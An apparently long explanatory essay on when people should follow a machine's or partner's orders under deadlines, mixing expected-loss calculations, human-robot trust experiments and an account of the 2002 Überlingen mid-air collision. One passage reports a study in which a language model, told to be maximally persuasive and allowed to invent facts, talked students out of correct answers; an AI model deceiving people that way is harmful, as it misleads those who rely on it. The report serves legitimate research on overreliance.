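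The crew can combine these cues by multiplying odds. Suppose the scout's directions have been good 95 times in 100, or odds of 19 to 1. If a silence like this one is ten times as common before a wrong order as before a right one, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a 66% chance that the order is right. The left-hand track then looks flooded, which is also ten times as likely if the order is wrong, so the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, or 16%. The crew now has good reason to think the order is wrong, but 16% is still above the 9% threshold, so it should turn. The flood may also make a wrong turn more harmful, however. If W were 60, the threshold would be 37.5%, and the crew should drive on.

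The multiplication is valid only if each cue adds independent evidence. A failed computer may cause a scout both to go silent and to choose a flooded track, so multiplying the two cues would partly count the same fault twice.

### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known evidence that people obey machines too readily comes from a staged fire emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). In the main experiment, a robot first led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it did this badly. A few minutes later, there was artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed its directions.

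Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In the bad runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several people it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. During the alarm, it directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter.

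The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes their worry that participants still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it make mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust depended more on the robot's purpose than on its performance.

The participants' choice to follow the robot looks less foolish when the consequences of a mistake are considered. The smoke was in the hallway they had used to enter, so an order to go another way fitted what they could see. Someone who thought the familiar route might be on fire would need only modest confidence in the robot to follow it. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, so that neither wrongly following the robot nor wrongly ignoring it would do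 them much harm. The stronger evidence of excessive obedience is a smaller follow-up test, in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

Some of the same researchers found much less obedience in a simulation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find the exit of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. In one version, they could lose a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. In the other, the screen announced an emergency and they "survived" only if they got out within a minute. The analysis covers 90 people in each version who chose the robot in the first round. For 60 of them, the robot took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place in that round.

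| Version | Chose the robot again after it did well | Chose the robot again after it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the emergency version, nearly half of the robot's users stopped using it after one failure. In the bonus version, most people kept using it, though only about half of them still said they trusted it. In their comments, they mentioned curiosity and a belief that a poor guide was better than none.

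The people who gave up on the robot did not necessarily overreact. The experimenters had told them that about half of those without a robot survived, so following it made sense only if they expected it to succeed more than half the time. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would, after one failure, put its chance of succeeding next time at one in three. The robot behaved the same way in the second round as in the first, so everyone who stopped following it was right to.

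Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in their results. The maze was on a screen, people chose at leisure before the clock started, and the robot had already failed at the same task it was going to repeat. In the staged fire, people chose on the spot, and the robot's earlier failure was in finding a meeting room. I would not conclude from either study that people in general obey machines too much or too little. People seem to trust a machine much less after an error if they can see that the error bears on the present order, and hardly any less if it seems unrelated.

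People may also follow a machine's advice more readily than a person's. When Jones and colleagues compared the two, students who received feedback accepted a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time.

### What a reason adds

A reason can change the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose the crew thinks the scout's order has a 70% chance of being right. If the order is "Turn left now, bridge out", ignoring it when it is right would be disastrous, so the 9% threshold applies and the crew should obey. If the order is "Turn left now, shorter route", the same mistake would waste only a few minutes. With M = 2 the threshold is 83%, and the crew should drive on. When the order comes without a reason, the crew has to guess which case it is in.

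A reason also tells the crew what to look for. If the crew can see traffic crossing the bridge, p falls. The reason still helps after the crew has decided to obey. If a fallen tree blocks the left-hand track, a crew that knows about the bridge will look for another way round it, while a crew given no reason can't tell whether to wait, turn back or take the next left.

The US Army Research Laboratory sorted this kind of information into levels in its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. An agent here is software that can form its own plans towards a goal. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the levels as follows:

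- Level 1 is what the agent is doing and planning.
- Level 2 is its reasoning.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, which may include how uncertain it is.

For the scout, level 1 would be "turning left", level 2 would add "bridge collapsed", and level 3 might add "track rejoins road in two kilometres, probably passable". The order in the example does not reach even level 1, because it gives the crew's next move but not the scout's.

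Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels on people acting as the operator of several different kinds of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Every participant did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight. As the information increased, participants made better choices, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Barnes and colleagues report that participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones. Workload and response times did not rise, although earlier studies had led the experimenters to expect that they would.

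The agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence, which participants received separately. They could therefore check the agent's reasoning against this information. An operator without that information might have found the reasoning as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

Later experiments with the SAT levels had less consistent results. One tested uncertainty information separately from the rest of level 3. Showing it improved people's decisions, mostly by helping them reject bad plans, but did not raise their trust. In another, with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, showing the robot's reasoning raised trust, and also showing its uncertainty added nothing. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, reviewed these studies and found no clear answer on how much information to provide or what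 kind.

Barnes and colleagues describe a convoy simulation that is closer to the scout's case. Participants supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. An agent suggested route changes when something unexpected happened. Short text explanations made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding superfluous detail worsened performance.

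A reason may also matter after the event, when the operator decides how to treat the partner next time. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because it was escorting someone out of the building, out of the player's sight. It told 19 players "I'm busy" and told the other 19 that it had to help someone evacuate first. It came back after 30 seconds, and the game continued identically for both groups. At intervals, players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 on a pop-up screen.

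| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little for trust at the moment of refusal, when a busy operator would be deciding what to do. By the end, trust among players who had received a reason had nearly returned to its starting level, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

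A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker support. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without a reason and 5.8 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall was statistically significant, but two falls of nearly the same size are not evidence that the groups differed. The longer message also implied that the robot would come back when it had finished, which "I'm busy" did not, so the implied promise of help may have contributed as much to the recovery as the reason did. The game also did not test obedience, because players had to use the robot for some fires whatever they thought of it.

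### Reasons that persuade without informing

A reason can raise trust in an order even when the order is wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with 420 students. On the last of five questions, the language model always disputed the student's answer, which was correct and which students were, on average, 95% confident about. Some students discussed the question with the model, while others saw only a single line claiming that a different answer was correct. Students gave up the right answer 42% of the time after the conversation and 17% of the time after the single line.

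Feedback made students less likely to give in, but the adviser's arguments still persuaded more of them than a bare line did. Among those who had seen it get the four earlier questions wrong, 21% gave in to its arguments and 6% to a bare line. Without feedback, the adviser persuaded 48% in conversation when it had always been wrong and 38% when it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance.

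The experimenters told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to invent facts, and students had up to five minutes to talk to it. A scout's one-line explanation is much less powerful. But a designer who judges explanations by how often crews comply would also be selecting for persuasiveness, perhaps without noticing.

Explanations have a similar effect when nobody is trying to deceive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The experimenters chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People still followed the advice more when they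 could see that the sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change their decisions.

The explanations in that experiment improved accuracy but did not help people override bad advice. A system that is right three times in four will raise most people's scores if they follow it more often. Someone who measured only accuracy would wrongly think the explanations had taught people to judge the advice.

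Other studies have had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, found that wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they came as bare labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. In the same study, experienced tutors were less easily misled than members of the public by bare labels and by highlighting, but the difference was not significant when the AI gave only written reasoning.

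Reasons seem to protect people when they can check them. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in conversations with language models, summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on a model's answers, while links to sources helped people reject the wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues likewise conclude from past research that a person's ability to verify a claim predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation. This distinction also accounts for the good results in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where operators had information that the agent lacked.

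A crew can check the reason "bridge out" if it can see the bridge or has a recent report about it. The crew should treat an order justified by "risk model predicts impassable terrain" much like an order with no reason, because it can't check that prediction.

### Short orders, reason codes and intent stated beforehand

There is a good case for leaving reasons out. At about 150 words a minute, "Turn left now" takes just over a second to say. A fifteen-word explanation would take about six more, which is most of the ten seconds before the fork, and the crew would have to understand it while driving. It would also block a shared radio channel for the other vehicles.

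The sender may also know better than the crew, and a crew that judges each reason for itself will sometimes reject a good order. Refusing a right order can do much more harm than obeying a wrong one. Suppose that 900 orders in 1,000 are right, that obeying a wrong order loses W = 10, and that refusing a right one loses M = 100. A crew that obeys every order loses 100 × 10 = 1,000. If reasons let the crew catch half of the wrong orders, it saves 500, but refusing just five of the 900 right orders loses the same amount. The crew would therefore have to judge reasons extremely well to do better than by obeying every order.

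That argument is strong only when the order is usually right and ignoring it would be disastrous. With M = 2, the crew could refuse 250 good orders before the losses cancelled the gain. The argument also depends on reasons being useful only for deciding whether to obey. The crew facing a fallen tree on the left-hand track has already obeyed, and it needs the reason to decide what to do next.

A one-word reason code is a compromise between a full explanation and none. The sender and crew agree beforehand on a short list, such as "hazard", "traffic" and "route", and every order includes one of these words, which adds less than half a second. From the code, the crew knows what to look for and roughly how high the stakes are, which determines their threshold for obeying. The code leaves out the evidence, so the crew can't judge whether the sender has good grounds, but a mistaken sender also has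 little room to argue them into an error.

In the convoy simulation, short explanations helped and superfluous ones hurt, but all were longer than one word, so the result supports codes only indirectly. Codes could also lose their effect through overuse. If "hazard" gets the quickest response, senders will be tempted to attach it to every order, and crews will learn to ignore it as they do an alarm that is usually false. The code should therefore come from whatever actually triggered the order, with "unknown" used for triggers not on the list.

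The other way to save time is to explain before setting out. A commander might tell the crew that the scout will order turns only to avoid dangerous ground, that they should obey at once, and that the aim is to reach the crossroads by dawn with all the vehicles. The crew then already knows the reason for "Turn left now." Armies have long worked this way with people. Barnes and colleagues write that soldiers are encouraged to use their initiative as long as they understand the intent of their original orders. A crew that knows the intent can find another route if the turn is impossible. It also has some grounds for refusing an order that would defeat the purpose. The same kind of knowledge let participants in Mercado and colleagues' study catch the agent's mistakes.

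Webb and Hunt propose something similar for robots in emergency work. Before a mission, the team would settle who is responsible for what, how much freedom the robot has in each task, and which conditions will change that freedom. Members would also learn where the robot is likely to fail. Webb and Hunt expect this to make the robot more predictable and to raise trust in the team as a whole, but they have not fully tested the proposal. They also concede that a team formed during an emergency will not have time for all of it.

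A briefing on intent covers only what someone foresaw. If the crew knows that the scout orders turns to avoid dangerous ground, and the scout then orders them back towards a minefield they passed an hour ago, the briefing can't explain the order. The scout may have found something worse ahead, or it may have failed. The crew has to judge the order without a reason, with a much larger W than before.

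## What a deadline does to checking

A crew that doubts an order can look for more evidence before it acts. It might radio the scout, study the map, or look down the left-hand track. Each check uses up some of the ten seconds before the fork, so it is worth making only if the result could change what the crew does. For example, a crew that would turn left whatever the map showed gains nothing by studying it.

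### What a check is worth

Suppose the order has a 70% chance of being right, obeying a wrong order causes a loss of 40, and ignoring a right one causes a loss of 100. A crew that must decide at once should obey, because 70% is above the obedience threshold of 40/140, or about 29%. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 if it obeys and 0.7 × 100 = 70 if it ignores the order.

Now give the crew a perfect check, which always reveals whether the order is right. The crew never obeys a wrong order, so the loss of 12 disappears. But the check takes time, and with probability q the delay ruins a right order because the crew reaches the fork too late to turn. The expected loss from checking is 0.7 × q × 100 = 70q, so checking beats obeying at once when

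70q < 12, that is, when q is below about 17%

This crew expects to lose 12 by obeying blindly, so a check can't be worth more than 12 to it. Checking is harder to justify when the scout is more trusted. If 95% of the scout's orders were right, obeying at once would lose only 2, and checking would be worthwhile only if the delay ruined no more than about one right order in fifty.

Checking a correct order can leave too little time to carry it out, and the chance of that depends on how close the deadline is. Suppose the crew needs between three and eight seconds to brake and make the turn, with every time in that range equally likely, and that the check takes three seconds.

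| Seconds left when the order arrives | Seconds left after the check | Chance that the delay ruins a right order | Expected loss from checking | Expected loss from obeying at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0% | 0 | 12 |
| 10.5 | 7.5 | 10% | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 20% | 14 | 12 |
| 9 | 6 | 40% | 28 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 60% | 42 | 12 |

As a deadline approaches, a check goes from harmless to doing more harm than good within a single second. With ten seconds left, the crew should turn without making that check, though it would still have time for a two-second one. The crew also needs to know that it has ten seconds, and an order to turn "now" doesn't specify the time left.

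Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the crew looks down the left-hand track, and the view seems wrong for 80% of wrong orders but also for 10% of right ones. A crew that relies on this check still obeys a fifth of the wrong orders, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.4. It also refuses a tenth of the right ones, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7. The total is 9.4 before counting any delay, so this check reduces the expected loss by 2.6, compared with 12 for the perfect check. It is worth making only if the delay would ruin fewer than about 4% of right orders.

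If the view made 15% of correct orders look wrong, checking it would be useless even if it took no time. An order that looked wrong would still have a 30% chance of being correct, just above the threshold for turning, so the crew should turn anyway.

### When pressure makes people lean on a machine

A short deadline rules out most checks, so people should rely more on what they already believe about the partner. They should follow a good partner more readily and ignore a poor one more readily. In the experiments, people increased their following of good partners more reliably than they increased their ignoring of poor ones.

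In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Those short of time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Rice and Keller published a related experiment the same year. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The extra time apparently let people overrule good advice with worse judgements of their own. The follow-up work suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find, perhaps because people who can easily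 see the target can check the aid's advice quickly and accurately.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how time pressure affects people's acceptance of bad advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a page of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason that participants could check. Those under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, although they could continue after the countdown reached zero.

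In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When the advice came with the puzzle, they accepted an inferior or wrong recommendation 56% of the time with clocks and 51% without, a difference that chance could explain. People who had worked with a clock also kept up their pace after it was removed, which blurred the comparison. So in the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with clocks throughout or with none.

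| | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Seconds per puzzle without clocks | Seconds per puzzle with clocks | Poor advice accepted without clocks | Poor advice accepted with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

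Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the clocks raised acceptance of poor advice by 18 percentage points, plus or minus about 11. They worked almost twice as fast and their scores barely fell, while people without advice lost far more accuracy. Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because an inferior medicine still earned half a point and participants could quickly confirm that it worked. Orders to turn at a fork seldom have such a middle result, so accepting bad advice could do much more harm there.

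People can use a machine more without deferring to it more. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked people to match missiles to missions and tightened the timing towards the end. Participants then used the automation more often, but their planning strategies did not change significantly.

### When pressure makes people ignore it

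In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some had a highly reliable aid, some had a poor one and some had none. Shortening the time did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid offset some of the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the participant's own assessment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites this work as evidence that people sometimes rely less on automation when time is short.

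When the time limit applies may explain part of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered alone before they saw an AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time after the advice appeared usually reduced reliance, presumably because people who have already settled on an answer need time to abandon it.

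*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, summarises the research differently. It reports that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and that having enough time after the advice makes them less likely to accept it blindly. Both summaries could be right about the time after the advice if extra seconds help people accept more of the good advice and less of the bad. The safest inference for the crew at the fork is that they will probably follow the scout if they have no view about which track to take, but may well ignore a late order if they have already begun to steer right.

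Participants in both versions of the maze study by Robinette and colleagues raced a clock, so the study can't show what a deadline does. It does suggest that a threat can make people less willing to rely on a machine before it has made any mistake. In the first round, 85% chose the robot guide in the version with a cash bonus, compared with 70% in the simulated emergency, where many explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

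### How individuals differ

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The researchers measured reliance by how far experts moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a small but statistically significant change.

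In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after the AI gave wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Overall, the AI still improved the experts' performance. A reliance of 0.54 is not in itself a sign of bias, because a rational person would move roughly halfway towards the estimate of an independent adviser of similar skill.

Experts with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. That confidence may have come partly from seeing an AI estimate close to their own, in which case their confidence would be a poor guide to whether the estimate was right.

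People with no special expertise also differed in how much they relied on advice. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into halves by how much poor advice they accepted. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without clocks. Only the half that accepted less poor advice scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. This comparison is partly circular because accepting poor advice lowers a score by definition, but a similar pattern appeared when the experimenters sorted people by the first ten minutes and scored only the last ten.

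Personality questionnaires hardly predicted who would be in the more dependent half, so a designer would have to learn how dependent an operator is by watching them work. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more dependent half scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the advice and 55% when the advice came with the puzzle. The others scored about the same either way and were slower when they had to answer first.

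### Recognising a situation without comparing options

All of this describes people weighing advice, but experienced crews may not work that way. The psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at the scene, argued that experts under pressure rarely compare options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, think of the response that usually suits it, imagine carrying it out, and act unless they foresee a problem.

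*From 911 to Hospital* offers partial support. It cites an experiment in which people under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, though their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Participants in the newer study similarly described "falling to the level of training". This evidence concerns what people do once they know which checklist applies. It doesn't show that they identified the situation correctly or did so without comparing alternatives.

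The loss of memory also weakens evidence from interviews. A commander who weighed two options for a few seconds may remember only the one she chose, and so describe her decision as immediate recognition. Klein's account is plausible for experts in familiar work, but interviews alone can't establish how often it holds.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, later agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has practised with good feedback. A fire commander usually sees how a fire develops after each decision, but a crew that obeys a scout rarely gets such feedback.

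An order is harder to judge when it clashes with the situation the crew has recognised. Suppose the crew has recognised an ordinary stretch of road, and the scout orders it to leave the road. The clash is evidence against the order, but its strength depends on how often right orders also clash. If 60% of wrong orders clash with what the crew has recognised and only 10% of right ones do, the chance that this order is right falls from 70% to 28%. That is just below the 29% threshold for obeying, so the crew should refuse.

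For a scout, however, 10% is probably far too low, because its purpose is to detect what the crew can't see. If half of its right orders clash with the crew's picture, the chance that this one is right falls only to 66%, and the crew should turn. An expert may find that hard to accept, because a situation she has recognised feels like something she can see, while the order is only a message. Training can help by including correct orders that contradict what the crew can see, so that surprising orders from the scout become familiar too.

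### What can happen before the deadline

The best time to check is before the vehicles set out, when a delay does no harm. If the crew studies the map that evening and learns that the left-hand track is firm, the loss from a wrong turn might fall from 40 to 10. The expected loss from obeying at once would then fall from 12 to 3, and the crew would not have used any of its ten seconds.

The crew can also decide in advance how it will respond. With a rule such as "Turn when the scout says so, unless you can see that the track is blocked", the crew only has to look at the track instead of working through the whole calculation. Webb and Hunt recommend advance agreements for robot teams, which would remove some of the calculation, but they also want the robot to pass certain dilemmas to a person during the mission, such as whether to go on watching a building or help a civilian leave. That person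 can take responsibility for the decision but has to make it before the deadline, and will need time to understand the dilemma unless the team has already agreed which task comes first.

Some information must still arrive with the order. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machines give short summaries to busy operators, and brief statements of confidence such as "High certainty: obstacle detected". An accurate statement would tell the crew, without a check, roughly how likely the order is to be right. The paper also suggests calming explanations for operators under stress and reassuring ones when the AI has performed badly. It presents a concept without experimental results, and the reassuring explanations look risky because they would encourage crews to obey just when the order is less likely to be right.

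A crew that rehearses only with correct orders may learn to turn quickly without learning when to refuse. In the first alien experiment, people kept the fast habits they had learned under time pressure even after the time limit was removed. Drills should include some wrong orders, with feedback afterwards.

The sender can also word an order so that the crew can undo its first action. "Slow down, expect a left turn" lets the crew act at once while it checks. Suppose that braking gives the crew three more seconds before the fork and adds a loss of 1 for the delay, whether or not the order is right. The crew then has time for a perfect three-second check in every row of the earlier table, and the expected loss is 1, compared with 12 for turning blindly. With the imperfect look down the track, the expected loss falls only to 10.4, because the crew still refuses some right orders.

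If the crew has to turn at once, the order could be "turn left and stop after fifty metres". If the turn is wrong, the loss might be 5 for backing out and 40 for carrying on, so a perfect check after the stop would reduce the expected loss to 1.5. This works only if those fifty metres are safe. A mine or an ambush at the entrance would make the first action irreversible, and a collision-avoidance order in an airliner may leave the pilots too few seconds for any preliminary step.

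Stating where to stop matters because people are slow to notice that a guide has failed. While preparing the maze study, Robinette and colleagues tried out a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

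## When the controller and the cockpit computer give opposite orders

Unlike the crew at the fork, airline pilots have two sources of orders. An air traffic controller on the ground and a collision-avoidance computer in the cockpit can each order a climb or a descent, often with no time for discussion. On 1 July 2002, a controller ordered a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend. Seven seconds later, as he finished speaking, the airliner's computer ordered a climb. The crew kept descending and hit a cargo aircraft whose own computer had ordered it to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

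### How the cockpit computer works

The cockpit computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which international standards call ACAS. It works without help from the ground. Airliners carry transponders, radios that reply to queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude, and TCAS queries the transponders around it every second. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes, and finds the bearing with a directional antenna. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, TCAS covers traffic up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.

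TCAS measures danger in seconds. The basic formula, as the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives it, is

τ = R / (−dR/dt)

where R is the distance between the aircraft and dR/dt is the rate at which that distance changes, which is negative when they are approaching each other. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when τ falls to about 48 seconds and a resolution advisory at about 35, provided that the aircraft are also too close in altitude. The two aircraft over Germany were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when their resolution advisories came, which gives a τ of 36 seconds.

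A traffic advisory is a warning. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on the display. The pilots should look for the aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre yet. A resolution advisory is an order to climb or descend. Before issuing it, the computers on the two aircraft coordinate by radio to choose opposite directions, so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". Each pilot has five seconds to begin a gentle manoeuvre towards a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the gap does not open quickly enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute, with only 2.5 seconds to respond. It can also reverse the directions. When the danger has passed, it announces "clear of conflict".

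The advisory doesn't include a reason. Pilots can see roughly where the other aircraft is, but they have to infer from their training that its crew has received the opposite order, because the display doesn't show it. The controller knows even less. In 2002, TCAS equipment could send its advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated the link, so a controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

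### The collision over Überlingen

The airliner was a Tupolev Tu-154M of Bashkirian Airlines, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The cargo aircraft was a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near the town of Überlingen, in German airspace that Swiss controllers in Zurich manage. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the flights from the recorders, the radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found no technical defect in either aircraft that contributed to the collision.

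One controller was working in the Zurich control room while his colleague rested, an informal practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians reorganising the system that night had removed the visual warning of conflicts from his screen and cut the main telephone lines. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen airport, using a different radio frequency at a second workstation. He tried seven times to telephone the airport, but the backup telephone had a fault. Meanwhile he did not notice that the Boeing, which he had cleared to climb, was now at the same height as the Tupolev. An ordinary descent would have restored the required separation only if he had ordered it a minute earlier.

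Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller in Zurich, whom they could not reach.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
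|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory, with the copilot away from his seat | |
| 43 | | | Begins to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | Begins to descend as its climb advisory sounds | Descend advisory, which the captain follows within about two seconds | Finishes the order |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb advisory, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
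| 29 | Acknowledges the order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 19 | | | Tells the Tupolev that the traffic is at two o'clock, when it is at ten o'clock |
| 13 | | Reports its TCAS descent by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | Advisory to climb faster, and the copilot again points out that it says to climb | | |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

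The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision and worked out that it was at their altitude. They probably expected to have to avoid it. The controller's order to descend came first, gave crossing traffic as the reason, and fitted what they knew. When the cockpit computer advised a climb, 36 seconds before the collision, the pilot was already pushing the control column forward, so following the advisory would have meant reversing a decision the crew had begun to carry out.

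The controller's second order ended the crew's discussion of the advisory. He had repeated the order because the crew had not acknowledged it, which the BFU thinks was due to their disagreement. He then saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not appear on it until eight seconds before the collision.

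The Boeing's pilots reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the radio channel was free. International procedures would have barred the controller from giving a contrary order once he knew of an advisory, but when the pilots reported it, he had already given both orders and was listening to another frequency.

### Who was in command of the Tupolev

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander flew from the left-hand seat, and an instructor sat on his right and worked the radio. The instructor was there because the airline required two supervised flights to Barcelona before a pilot could go there alone. The airline's documents named the commander as pilot in command, but the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU, the German accident investigation agency, concluded that it was the instructor, who was the company's chief pilot. He was twelve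 years younger than the commander and had about 3,500 fewer flying hours. Accounts of the accident still differ over who replied that the controller was guiding them down. The FAA attributes the reply to the commander, and the BFU attributes it to the instructor.

The copilot, who twice pointed out the climb advisory, sat behind the commander and had no duties on that flight and no authority to act on the advisory. The BFU thinks he alone judged it correctly. Six seconds after the advisory, the commander briefly pulled the control column back. The investigators think he was only steadying the descent, though he might have been starting to respond to the advisory or the copilot.

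A clearer chain of command would probably not have changed the outcome. The instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking, and nothing on the recording suggests that the commander objected. Even if every document had named the instructor as pilot in command, he would still have ordered the crew to descend. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when his advisory came and had no one else's order to weigh against it.

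### What the manuals required

Both crews could find support in their manuals for what they did. The Boeing's operator required its pilots to follow an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre against it, and they had practised this in a simulator. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the crew's lookout and obedience to the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision and treated TCAS as an additional instrument. The same manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but listed the response to a climb advisory under "recommendations". The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it, and neither pilot had ever responded to a real advisory.

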